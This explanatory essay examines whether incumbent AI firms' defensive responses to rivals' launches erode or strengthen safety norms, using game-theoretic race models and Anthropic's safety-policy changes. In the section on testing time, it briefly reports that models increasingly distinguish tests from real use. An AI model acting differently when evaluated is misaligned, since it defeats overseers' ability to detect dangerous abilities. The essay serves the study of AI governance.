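# How established AI and technology firms respond to rivals' AI, and what this does to safety norms

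## Incumbents, defensive responses and safety norms

When a company releases a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) system, the responses of the firms whose business it threatens can change how carefully the whole industry tests and releases AI. In December 2022 Google's management declared a "code red" over ChatGPT, a chatbot that the much smaller OpenAI had released weeks before, as Grant and Metz reported for The New York Times. By December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declared a code red over Google's Gemini 3 model, according to *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025).

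An incumbent is a firm with an established position in a market that a rival's AI threatens, and the rival is the challenger. These roles depend on the market and the date. Google was the incumbent in search in 2022 and the challenger in chatbots in 2025, and a firm can hold both roles at once. A claim that incumbents are careless or cautious therefore means little unless the reader knows which market it concerns. Most of the firms discussed here are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

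A defensive response is a move an incumbent makes mainly to protect its position after a rival's advance. The incumbent can launch faster by bringing a release date forward, moving staff onto the product or cutting testing time. It can lobby against rules that would slow it down or for rules that would slow its rivals. It can also merge with another firm, form a partnership or make a licence-and-hire deal, in which a large firm hires a start-up's leaders and licenses its technology without buying the company. These moves are not always defensive, because firms also launch, lobby and merge when no rival has advanced, and a firm that releases a product a month after a rival does may have planned it for a year.

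### What a safety norm is, and what can change

A safety norm is a practice that AI developers expect of one another and are criticized for dropping. The usual example is testing a model before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack. If one developer skips the tests, the norm survives as long as others object, but if nobody does, testing is only a habit, even if most firms still do it.

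A company's promises, actions, disclosures and legal obligations can change independently. Companies make their promises mostly in safety frameworks, published policies that state which AI abilities trigger which safeguards. They disclose information mostly in system cards, the reports on tests and risks that developers publish with their models.

| | Erosion | Strengthening |
|---|---|---|
| Promises | The company withdraws a commitment, raises the level of danger that triggers a safeguard, or makes its duties depend on what rivals do | The company adds a commitment, or words one precisely enough for outsiders to tell whether it keeps it |
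| Conduct | It tests for less time, launches before the results are in, or moves safety staff to product work | It tests more thoroughly, or holds back a model that fails |
| Disclosure | The system card comes late, leaves out test results, or never appears | Full results appear at launch, and outside testers are free to publish theirs |
| Law | Legislators repeal, postpone or displace a duty | Legislators create a duty with penalties, or extend one to firms that never promised anything |

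A company's safety promises can differ from its practices. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey written with guidance from more than 100 experts, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. That is progress in what companies promise, but the report found little evidence on how consistently they carry out such practices, partly because so few incidents are publicly recorded. A company can also drop a promise and continue testing exactly as before, or test more and publish less.

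Bengio and colleagues note that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn voluntary practices into legal requirements. Where legislators require what careful firms already do, those firms may not change their conduct at all. But they lose the freedom to stop, which may matter a good deal if a rival later puts them under pressure.

### Why a rival's launch can make caution dearer

Whether a firm spends another three months on tests depends partly on how much it would gain by releasing three months earlier. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) compares what a monopolist and an inventor in a competitive industry would gain from the same invention. The invention replaces profits the monopolist already earns, so the monopolist gains only the difference between the new profits and the old.

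Suppose an incumbent earns 100 a year from its old product and would earn 120 from a new one, so switching gains it 20. A newcomer that could take the whole market with the new product would gain 120, because it has no old profits to give up. The difference of 100 is the profit the incumbent was already making. Economists call this the replacement effect, because a monopolist with a better product merely replaces itself. Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, traces the name to the economist Jean Tirole.

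Arrow proved that a monopolist gains less from an invention that cuts unit cost from c to c′ than an outside inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry. The monopolist gains P′ − P, where P is its profit before the invention and P′ is its profit afterwards. If the cost cut is large enough to make the old method irrelevant, the outside inventor can collect all of P′. If the cut is small, producers can fall back on the old method, so the inventor can charge at most c − c′ per unit. The monopolist still gains less, because it restricts output to keep its price up and so saves on fewer units. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, points out that when the invention is a new product, a monopolist can sometimes earn more from it than a newcomer could, by selling the old and new products to different customers.

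Google's position in 2022 looked much like that of Arrow's monopolist. Grant and Metz reported that Google had already built a chatbot that could compete with ChatGPT. But advertising brought in more than 80% of its revenue, and people who get a direct answer have less reason to click on an ad.

If the rival launches first, the incumbent can no longer earn its old 100. It earns 30 if it does nothing and 70 if it responds with its own product, so responding gains it 40. The firm is worse off than before either way, but it now has twice as much to gain by acting. If every three months of delay costs 25% of the gain, three months of extra safety tests now cost the incumbent 10, up from 5 before the rival's launch.

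The doubling depends on the figures. If responding brought in only 45, the gain would be 15 and the tests would cost less than 4, which is less than before the rival appeared. Delay becomes more expensive only when the rival's launch reduces what the incumbent would earn without responding by more than it reduces what the incumbent would earn from the new product. In the example, these reductions are 70 and 50. A firm so badly beaten that it cannot win its customers back has little reason to hurry. A quarter's delay costs the newcomer 30, so the newcomer had the strongest reason to skimp on tests all along.

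### Moving early to keep rivals out

Arrow defined monopoly by barriers to entry, and said that a temporary monopoly, open to newcomers with their own innovations, should count as closer to competition. His result therefore fits an incumbent that sees no threat much better than one that does, and few AI firms are that secure.

In a 1982 model by Richard Gilbert and David Newbery, which Gilbert later summarised, a monopolist and an entrant compete for the patent on a new technology, and whichever spends more wins it. The entrant will spend up to what it would earn by competing against the old product. The monopolist will spend up to the profit it would lose if it had to compete with the entrant. Because competition pushes prices down, two competing firms usually earn less between them than a single monopolist would, so the monopolist has more to lose than the entrant has to gain.

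In the earlier example, the incumbent earns 120 if it alone has the new product and 30 if the rival gets there first, so it has 90 at stake. If the rival would earn only 80 from winning, because it would share the market with the old product, the incumbent has more at stake and outspends it. With no rival in sight, the incumbent valued the new product at only 20. Since the winner takes everything in such a contest, a delay that lets the rival in first costs the incumbent the full 90, not a quarter of it. On these assumptions, an incumbent has the most reason to rush when it sees a challenger coming, more than when a challenger has already overtaken it.

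Economists soon challenged the model's assumptions. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, assumed that spending raises the chance of success but does not guarantee it, and reached the opposite result, that the incumbent invests less than the challenger. The incumbent keeps collecting its old profits until somebody succeeds, so Arrow's replacement effect applies again. Gilbert adds that the original result can survive uncertainty if the old product is a close enough substitute for the new one. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that the model does not let the winner sell its patent. If it can, an entrant that is better at research always wins the race. The incumbent's natural defence is then to buy the result, which is one reason to treat deals and faster launches as substitutes.

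The patent assumption fits AI worst. Goldman recounts that Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design on which modern chatbots rest, but this did not keep OpenAI out of the market. Without a patent, the case for moving early depends on first-mover advantage, the lasting gain in customers, data or reputation from launching before rivals. OpenAI's alarm in 2025 suggests that a head start in chatbots protects a firm much less than a perfect patent would.

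Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, offers one of the more careful empirical answers to which force wins in practice. He studied makers of hard disk drives from 1981 to 1998. Incumbents innovated less than entrants, even though they had strong motives to move early and lower costs. Reluctance to eat into sales of their existing drives accounts for at least 57% of the gap. This gives Arrow some support, but disk drives are very different from chatbots, and the study covers how readily firms innovate, not how well they test.

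### When the harm falls on other people

Testing also benefits the firm, because a model that fails in public can lead to lawsuits, lost customers and a damaged reputation. Suppose the extra quarter of testing would spare the incumbent an expected loss of 8. A firm that cares only about profit would run the tests before the rival's launch, when they cost 5, but not afterward, when they cost 10.

Suppose the same tests would also spare people outside the firm an expected loss of 24. Economists call a harm or benefit to people other than the firm causing it an externality. The firm counts only its own expected loss of 8, but the tests avert a total expected loss of 32, which makes them worth running both before and after the launch (leaving aside what customers lose by waiting).

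Bengio and colleagues expect this gap to be widest where harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. Their example is AI that people use to make sexual images of someone without consent. The victim suffers the psychological and social harm, while the developer may bear none of it. Courts could in principle make the developer pay damages, but it is unclear how far existing liability law applies when responsibility is spread across the model's developer, the firm that built the application and the user.

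A developer with no rivals would still ignore harm to the public, but competition makes this problem worse. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models AI development and splits the conditions under which firms race into the effect of discounting future gains and losses, the hazard that each firm imposes on others, and the contest between firms. This distinction matters for mergers, because combining two rivals removes the contest between them but gives the merged firm no more reason than before to take harm to the public into account.

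One firm's safety work can also benefit other firms. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider whose spending on safety makes the products of all the firms it supplies safer. A provider that could not charge for that benefit would have less reason to pay for it. Consistent with this, subscription fees in the model raise both the provider's safety investment and its profit.

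### Motive and effect

Defensive responses are self-interested by definition, but they aren't necessarily bad for safety. Google was slow to release chatbots before 2022, probably partly to protect its advertising revenue and partly out of fear for its brand. Either way, the public got access to an unreliable technology later than it might have. If advertising was the main reason, the restraint was never much of a norm and was likely to end once waiting meant losing business to a rival. Similarly, a company may lobby for compulsory tests because it knows that smaller rivals will struggle to afford them, and the tests may still catch a dangerous model. Good motives don't guarantee safety, since a developer that sincerely fears careless rivals may rush to stay ahead of them.

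The evidence for a firm's motives, such as internal memos and lobbying records, also differs from the evidence for the effects of its actions, such as release dates, test reports and the text of laws. A damning memo, for example, is poor evidence that anyone cut a test short.

People disagree about how defensive responses affect safety norms. Some argue that they erode the norms, because firms that fall behind take more risks and their rivals then do the same. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes this pattern among players in a game. Others argue that defensive responses can strengthen safety norms, because an incumbent with customers and a reputation to protect may compete by being more trustworthy than its challenger. Still others argue that incumbents use safety rules to protect themselves, by backing requirements that raise their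 rivals' costs more than their own.

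## The case that defensive responses erode safety

The case that defensive responses erode safety rests on four claims: careful testing takes time, delay loses a firm customers, a firm bears only part of the harm its unsafe product causes, and when one firm cuts its testing, its rivals cut theirs to keep up. If all four claims are true, a threatened incumbent can do lasting damage even if it is neither reckless nor indifferent to safety. It can set off a race to the bottom, in which each firm cuts safety because its rivals do or may, and all of them end up worse off than if none had.

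### From a sprint to a market

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) gave the argument an early mathematical form. It models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

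Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 0, teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In one example, two teams know each other's capabilities, enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up can win by choosing a little under 0.3. That gives the runner-up nearly a 30% chance of success, and it would get nothing by losing. The leader therefore has to cut its safety level to 0.2, where the runner-up could win only by dropping every precaution. The leader still wins, but it has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a lead of 0.6 would reduce the risk to 40%.

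In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader cuts safety only to defend its position, and it cuts more when its rival is closer. Adding more teams usually increases the danger too. They expect precautions in a real race to ratchet down, with each team lowering its own slightly in response to the others.

They also found, to their surprise, that the teams are safest when they don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own. A rival's launch would then be dangerous partly because it reveals the rival's capabilities. A later paper, *Information Hazards in AI Races*, qualifies this finding. Firms that discover they are far apart may compete less, while firms that discover they are close may start cutting corners on safety. The second case applies to an incumbent that learns from a rival's product launch that it has lost its lead.

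*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, moved the argument to companies that may have to race forever just to stay ahead. This describes the chatbot market better than a race that ends when somebody wins. The paper treats safety as a collective action problem, in which every company would prefer that all were careful but each expects to gain by being less careful itself. The three acknowledged that their argument depends on at least a moderate first-mover advantage, which might not exist, and that they were analysing pessimistic scenarios rather than making a forecast.

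Government-commissioned assessments have since made the same argument. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a strong incentive for developers to cut corners on testing when doing so would give them the lead in capability. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues add that a firm that delays a release for more tests risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. These statements describe incentives but don't show that developers have acted on them.

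### Launch or wait

A small example shows how sensible firms can reach an outcome none of them wants. Two firms each have a new model and must decide whether to launch it now or test it for another quarter. The table gives one firm's expected payoff, and the other firm faces the same choice.

| | Rival waits | Rival launches |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm waits** | 10 | 3 |
| **Firm launches** | 12 | 6 |

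Each firm does better by launching, whatever its rival does. It gets 12 instead of 10 if the rival waits, and 6 instead of 3 if the rival launches. So both launch and get 6, although each would have got 10 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither firm has made a mistake, so better judgment by either one would not change the outcome.

If the lone launcher's payoff is cut from 12 to 9, perhaps because its lead would not last, a firm does better by waiting when it expects its rival to wait. Launching is still better when it expects its rival to launch. "Both wait" and "both launch" are therefore each stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

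Askell and colleagues weight each payoff by the probability p that the rival will cooperate by waiting. Waiting is then worth 10p + 3(1 − p) and launching 9p + 6(1 − p), so waiting is better only if p is above 75%. A firm that puts the chance at 70% launches, even though it thinks its rival will probably wait. In this version of the game, a leaked memo suggesting that a rival is in a hurry could be enough to start a rush that neither firm wanted.

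Some of the disagreement about AI races is about which payoffs are right. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at every kind of task). It argues that advocates of racing overrate the prize, underrate the danger and forget that racing makes opponents race too. If so, the lone launcher's payoff is closer to 9 than to 12, or lower still.

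### Where the payoffs come from

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) derives such payoffs from assumptions about the technology and the market. In its model, two identical firms each have an AI product that may be unsafe. In the first of two periods, each firm either launches or waits. Launching reveals whether the product is safe. If it isn't, the firm withdraws the product and pays for part of the damage. A firm that waits tests its product privately. The tests can miss a danger but never raise a false alarm. In the second period, a firm that waited can launch if its tests found no danger.

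The results depend on two further assumptions. First, the firms' risks are correlated, because many AI systems use similar methods and a flaw in one firm's product suggests a flaw in the other's. Second, a firm that launches a safe product early has a first-mover advantage and keeps more than half the market when a latecomer enters.

In a hypothetical example, a safe product with the market to itself earns 100 per period, an unsafe one costs its maker 450, and each product has a 20% chance of being unsafe. A firm that launches early and alone then loses 10 on average in the first period, because it has an 80% chance of earning 100 and a 20% chance of losing 450. Tests catch every danger, and the correlation between the two products' risks is halfway between independent and identical, so both products are safe 72% of the time. The two firms together would do best to wait, because they would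 learn as much from tests as from a launch, without the damage. Whether they wait depends on how much of the market an early launcher would keep.

| Share the early launcher keeps | Both wait | Both launch | Lone launcher | Lone waiter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 44 | 39 | 48 | 30 | Both launch |
| 60% | 44 | 39 | 41 | 37 | Both launch or both wait |
| 55% | 44 | 39 | 38 | 40 | Both wait |

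At 70%, the early launcher keeps 20 more than it would under an equal split. It gets the extra 20 only if both products are safe, so the advantage is worth about 14 on average. That exceeds the expected loss of 10, so each firm launches early regardless of what the other does.

At 60% the advantage is worth only about 7, too little to justify launching alone. But if the rival launches, the two firms split both the market and the expected loss, which falls to 5 each, so a firm expects to lose less by following a rival into a premature launch than by leading one. Choi and colleagues call the result a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out, and find that it greatly widens the range of conditions under which firms launch too early. At 55% the advantage is worth less than 4, and both firms wait.

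Similar technology makes the race more likely. An early lead has value only if the rival's product is also safe, since otherwise there is no rival to hold off. If the early launcher's share is 64%, the lead is worth about 9 when the products' risks are independent and about 11 when they are identical. Only the second figure exceeds the expected loss of 10, so similarity alone can make a possible race inevitable.

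Competition can also produce too few launches. If tests are imperfect and both products share the same flaws, either firm can learn whether its own product is safe by letting the other launch first. If the chance of danger is raised to 24%, tests catch 80% of unsafe products, and the early launcher gets a 55% share, each firm gets 22 if both launch and 19 if both wait. If only one launches, it gets 10 and the other gets 34. Neither firm launches, because each does better by waiting for the other to go first.

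Choi and colleagues call this "insufficient entry", a name that can mislead because the benchmark is the firms' joint profit rather than public welfare. If an unsafe product would harm the public enough, and the two periods count about equally, the public is better off when neither firm launches early, even though the firms miss out on profit.

In one model where a firm's liability equals its profit from a safe product, firms race when the chance of danger is low, launch too rarely when it is higher, and would not launch early even without a rival when it is higher still. A 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, summarized in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives a comparable result, in which racing can continue indefinitely when risk is low but not when it is high. Better tests do not always reduce the problem, partly because a firm with an accurate test learns less by watching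 its rival and so has less reason to wait.

The model's two firms are identical, so neither is an incumbent with existing profits to protect. The model also covers only when firms launch, not how much they spend on making their products safer, which Choi and colleagues name as the next thing to study. It therefore supports the claim that competition can cause premature launches much better than the claim that threatened incumbents are the worst offenders.

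### Testing costs time

Critics of the first premise can point out that safety work often improves the product, since customers dislike chatbots that invent facts. Engineers can also run many tests while development continues. Some formal models, such as the one in *To regulate or not* (2019), simply assume that developers who ignore safety procedures move faster.

Askell and colleagues assume only that money spent on safety speeds a company up less than the same money spent elsewhere. A firm also cannot finish testing a model for dangerous abilities until the model is complete, so some of the work always falls between completion and launch. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a theoretical study of such tests, observes that a firm which can guess its rivals' release dates faces a soft deadline, and so has a reason to keep its evaluations short. Good tests are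 also getting harder to run. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a quick check may miss a dangerous ability.

### Delay costs market share

The argument looks weakest in assuming that firms gain by moving first. Late entrants can copy the leader's research, see what customers want and wait for the rules to become clear. Askell and colleagues cite work finding that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. Google's recovery in chatbots, three years after ChatGPT appeared, fits that pattern.

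Choi and colleagues give several reasons why AI might be different. Users' questions and corrections help a firm improve its model, a lab with a better model can use it to build the next one faster, and an assistant that has learned a person's habits is inconvenient to replace. They acknowledge research suggesting that user data may bring little benefit in some settings, for instance where extra data soon stops helping.

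A defender of the view can reply that a firm acts on what it believes, so the fear of falling behind may be enough to make it rush. In the 60% case above, a firm rushes only to avoid being the one left waiting, with no hope of getting ahead. The reply is fair, but the firm in that example is right about its payoffs. Executives who keep seeing late entrants catch up should eventually fear delay less, so the argument is weak if it assumes they never learn.

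### The firm bears only part of the harm

A large enough accident would hurt the company that caused it, whatever the courts decided. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one participant expects developers to be careful because they want to avoid an "AI Three Mile Island", a reference to the 1979 accident at an American nuclear power station. The participant thinks developers fear a backlash from the public and regulators.

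Fear of a disaster slows a race less than one might expect. Askell and colleagues think a company may give too little weight to the very worst outcomes because it can lose no more than it owns. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that if a catastrophe would strike everyone no matter who caused it, a firm that expects its rival to launch something equally dangerous faces the same catastrophe whether or not it launches, so only the prize affects its decision. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that firms in Armstrong's model cut safety even though a disaster would hit them all equally.

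A firm can completely disregard the risk of catastrophe when deciding how fast to move only if a rival is certain to build an equally dangerous system. A firm that thinks its own haste adds to the risk still has a reason to slow down. The teams in Armstrong's model weigh that added risk, but in a close race, doing so is not enough to keep them safe.

The argument also works without this premise. Choi and colleagues show that a firm with no competitors launches at the right time for society if its liability equals D/(1 + C), where D is the total damage and C is what customers gain from a safe product, both measured in units of the firm's profit. If the damage in the example is 900 and customers gain as much as the firm does, the right liability is 450, which the firms in the example already face. At that level a single firm would wait, but two competing firms still launch too early if whoever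 launches first gets 70% of the market. Making firms pay for more of the harm can reduce the problem, but the right liability for a single firm may be too low once it has a rival.

### Rivals copy cuts

The last premise, stated in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), is that when one company cuts its testing, the others come under pressure to match it. Yet firms in other industries gain a great deal from being early without abandoning safety. Drug companies, for example, still run trials even though they want to reach the market first.

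Askell and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces make companies in older industries pay for more of the harm they cause, which raises the minimum level of safety. If so, the example of drug companies is not reassuring until AI has a similar minimum. Even then, safety can fall below it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) lists the two Boeing 737 Max crashes, which killed 346 people after inadequate testing and pilot training, among the disasters to which competitive pressure contributed. Boeing was an established company responding to a new aircraft from Airbus, in an industry with a safety regulator.

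A more serious objection is that developers compete repeatedly. If a firm cuts its tests today, its rivals may cut theirs tomorrow, and that prospect could keep everyone careful. Askell and colleagues accept that repetition makes cooperation easier. But retaliation works only if firms can tell who has cheated, and they can see a competitor's release date much more easily than its testing. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up. A firm that cannot check on its rivals has to guess what they are doing, and in the example above it needed to be more than 75% sure.

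The premise that firms copy their rivals still needs the most evidence. In Choi and colleagues' model, a firm sometimes responds to a rival's launch by waiting to see what happens. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) warns that competition does not always reduce safety, and that anyone who claims it does so in a particular setting must show it there. The players who took more risks in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* had no lawyers, regulators or customers to answer to.

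### What the view predicts

If defensive responses erode safety, a firm that loses its lead should test its next models for less time, and the change should come soon after the rival's launch or news of it. System cards should arrive later or contain less. The effect should be strongest where competitors are close, and weak among developers that are far ahead or too far behind to catch up.

If defensive responses erode safety, cuts to testing should also spread from one developer to others, including some whose own products were selling well. Frontier developers would start adding clauses to their safety frameworks that make their duties depend on what rivals do, known here as competitor clauses. In time, fewer people in the industry would object when a developer skips a test, and the norm itself would have weakened.

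A firm under pressure from rivals would probably cut the tests that mainly protect outsiders, such as checks on whether a model can help someone build a weapon, before the tests that keep its customers happy, such as checks for wrong answers.

Shorter testing times alone would not show that defensive responses erode safety, because developers may have found faster ways to test. If that were the reason, testing times would fall at about the same rate for leading and trailing firms, whether or not a rival had just launched. To support the case, testing times would have to fall more at firms under threat than at other firms. The case would be much weaker if threatened firms regularly delayed launches to test more, or if developers responded to a rival's carelessness by advertising their own caution.

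## The case that defensive responses can strengthen safety

An incumbent that loses ground to a rival can respond without cutting its tests. It may have too much revenue at stake to take that risk, try to win customers back by being the safer choice, or show restraint because it can see its rivals doing the same.

### More to lose

In the earlier example, an extra quarter of testing spares the incumbent an expected loss of 8 but costs it 10 once a rival has launched, so a firm that cares only about profit skips the tests. Suppose the expected loss of 8 comes from a 4% chance of a scandal that would cost the firm 200. If the firm also sells other products whose customers would leave after such a scandal, the cost might be 400. Testing would then spare it an expected loss of 16, more than the 10 it costs, so the firm would test despite the rival. A start-up with one product and few customers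 has much less to lose from the same failure.

The argument weakens as the incumbent loses business, because a firm that has lost most of its customers has little left to protect. Caution should therefore be strongest when a challenger has appeared but hasn't yet taken much of the market. But in Gilbert and Newbery's model, that is also when the incumbent has the most reason to rush, so theory alone doesn't settle which motive is stronger.

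Customers can also punish a firm only for harm they notice and can trace to it. A chatbot that insults people causes a scandal within hours, but nobody may ever learn that a model gave someone slightly better help with a biological weapon. Customers choosing between chatbots can't judge that risk, because even the developer may be unable to measure it. Anthropic (2026), announcing the third version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, reported that its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge. The company can therefore no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results remain ambiguous.

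Published promises are a partial remedy, since outsiders can sometimes see a broken promise when they can't see the danger behind it. Karnofsky (2026) explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that such policies rely on companies wanting to avoid the embarrassment of missing their own standards. He helped devise the idea in 2023 and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy. He credits the policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. That took work across many departments, including dealing with customers whose harmless requests the filters had blocked, and he doubts the company would have done it without the policy.

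Embarrassment can also discourage a company from finding a danger. Under its old policy, Anthropic would have had to slow down or pause if it declared that a model had reached certain higher levels of ability. Karnofsky describes enormous pressure to conclude that its models had not reached them, although he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions. Outsiders would struggle to check such conclusions because, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic still sets its own safety goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

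### Competing to be safer

Competition over safety is part of Anthropic's stated purpose. *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists among the company's values a "race to the top", in which developers "must compete to develop the most safe and secure AI systems". In 2026 Anthropic described this as a race in which "different industry players are incentivized to improve, rather than weaken" their safeguards. It had hoped that other companies would publish frameworks similar to its own, and that these would become industry standards or shape new laws. In TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company did not want to cast its rivals as villains, and hoped to move the whole industry to a point where "everyone can be the good guy".

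A race to the top can have the same structure as a race to the bottom. Suppose two firms each earn 10. A safety measure costs 4, and a firm that adopts it alone wins customers worth 6 from its rival. The table gives one firm's payoff.

| | Rival does not adopt | Rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm does not adopt** | 10 | 4 |
| **Firm adopts** | 12 | 6 |

Each firm does better by adopting the measure, whatever the other does, yet when both adopt it, each gets 6 instead of the 10 it would get if neither did. This too is a prisoner's dilemma, but here the public gains from it.

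If the measure costs 7, a firm that adopts it alone gets 9 instead of 10, and one that adopts it after its rival gets 3 instead of 4. Neither firm adopts it, even if it would save many lives. Competition for customers can therefore spread a safety measure only if the measure costs less than the business it wins. Customers must also be able to tell which firms have adopted it.

### What has spread so far

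Safety frameworks are the best example of a practice that spread. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and within months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar ones. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined them later. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in March 2025 and the same number in its December update (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed Mistral AI, Minimax and Zhipu among the companies that had agreed to the Seoul commitments but had not published a framework.

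It is hard to know how much of this was due to competition. The sixteen promises were made at a summit, where companies may have signed to please governments. Karnofsky recalls that he and METR developed and pitched the idea in 2023, so some developers may have responded to these advocates rather than to Anthropic's example. Anthropic was then a challenger, much smaller than Google. If OpenAI and Google published frameworks to avoid looking less careful than a newcomer, their defensive response strengthened a safety norm, but the timing alone doesn't show that this was their reason.

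Frameworks are also easy to publish, but their more demanding commitments have held up less well. Williams and Freund report that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. It also turned a security standard meant to stop state-backed attackers from stealing its models into a recommendation for the whole industry. Its new promise to match rivals' better safeguards applies only where the cost is comparable. Karnofsky doesn't believe such a policy would lead any frontier developer to slow down much unilaterally.

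The filters that block help with biological weapons are better evidence for a race to the top, because they take effort and sometimes annoy paying customers. Anthropic says some other companies have introduced similar ones. But it describes the cost of its own safeguards as reasonable, so the filters show that moderately expensive practices can spread but offer little evidence about whether very expensive ones can.

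Safety practices that are easy for firms to adopt may still matter a good deal. Karnofsky observes that policymakers find it much easier to require what developers already do than what nobody has tried. Anthropic says the principles behind the voluntary frameworks helped inform laws in California, New York and the European Union that require frontier developers to publish their own frameworks. Once a law requires every firm to take a precaution, a careful firm no longer loses business to rivals that skip it.

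### Holding back together

Some safety measures, most obviously slowing down, cost too much for any firm to adopt alone. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. The paper appeared in September 2026, the month several heads of AI companies publicly backed pacing.

In the model, each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's readiness, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only while the leading firm's capability exceeds this threshold, and the risk can grow as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If the leader pauses, the risk remains until the threshold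 catches up with its capability.

Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit at a rate α, and each unit of its rival's lowers it at a smaller rate β. If both race, their profits grow at α − β. If both pace, moving along the threshold at speed g, their profits grow at only g(α − β), but they face no danger. Let r be the rate at which firms discount the future. Let λ be the effective hazard, meaning the constant risk that would make racing from the threshold exactly as valuable as it is under the actual, changing risk. For every unit of current profit, the two courses are worth:

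- both pace: 1 / (r − g(α − β))
- both race: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is worth more when λ is above (1 − g)(α − β), the growth that the firms give up by pacing together. But a firm whose rival will race regardless gives up more growth by slowing down, (1 − g)α, so it slows down only if λ is above that larger amount. These two thresholds create three regions, shown here for α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

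| Effective hazard | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Only racing is stable |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing is stable |
| Above 1 | Only pacing is stable |

Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in the middle region, with an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3. Pacing together from the threshold is worth 0.40 to each firm, and racing together is worth about 0.345. A firm with a small lead can slow down until its rival catches up. Slowing down is worth about 0.370 to the leader if the rival then joins it in pacing, but only about 0.340, slightly less than racing from the start, if the rival races on and the leader has to follow. Whether the leader slows down therefore depends on what it expects its rival to do afterward. The threat to race forever if either firm stops pacing can keep both pacing, much as the prospect of retaliation might keep firms from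 cutting their tests.

Even when pacing succeeds, a firm that is behind keeps racing until it catches up, while the leader may pause to wait for it. Only the leader's capability creates risk, so the follower adds none by catching up, and it earns more with a better model. If the follower slowed down, the leader would have less reason to wait.

In the model, an overtaken incumbent is the follower, so it has no reason to slow down and its racing is assumed to be harmless. That assumption makes sense for a disaster that only the most capable AI system could cause, but much less for a chatbot launched without proper tests, which can hurt people even if a rival has a better one. The model is therefore a reason to hope for restraint from leaders, but not from the firms trying to catch them.

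Restraint can also come too late. If capability is already far above the threshold, the leader races on, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean forgoing a great deal of growth while being exposed to disaster the whole time.

### When rivals can't see inside

A developer can have a much better model internally than the one it sells. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a delay between building a model and deploying it, during which the model is hidden from the rival and creates neither profit nor risk. If the delay lasts L, a firm that secretly races can build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds. It keeps that lead even if both then race, so a longer delay makes cheating more attractive.

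Pacing fails with any delay if the risk is low, can survive any delay if the risk is high enough, and survives only a short delay at levels in between. In the example, a period is the time a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. If the hazard is 0.9 everywhere above the threshold, the firms can tolerate a delay of about 0.6 periods. If the hazard is 0.6, they can tolerate less than 0.1 periods, even though pacing would still be better for both.

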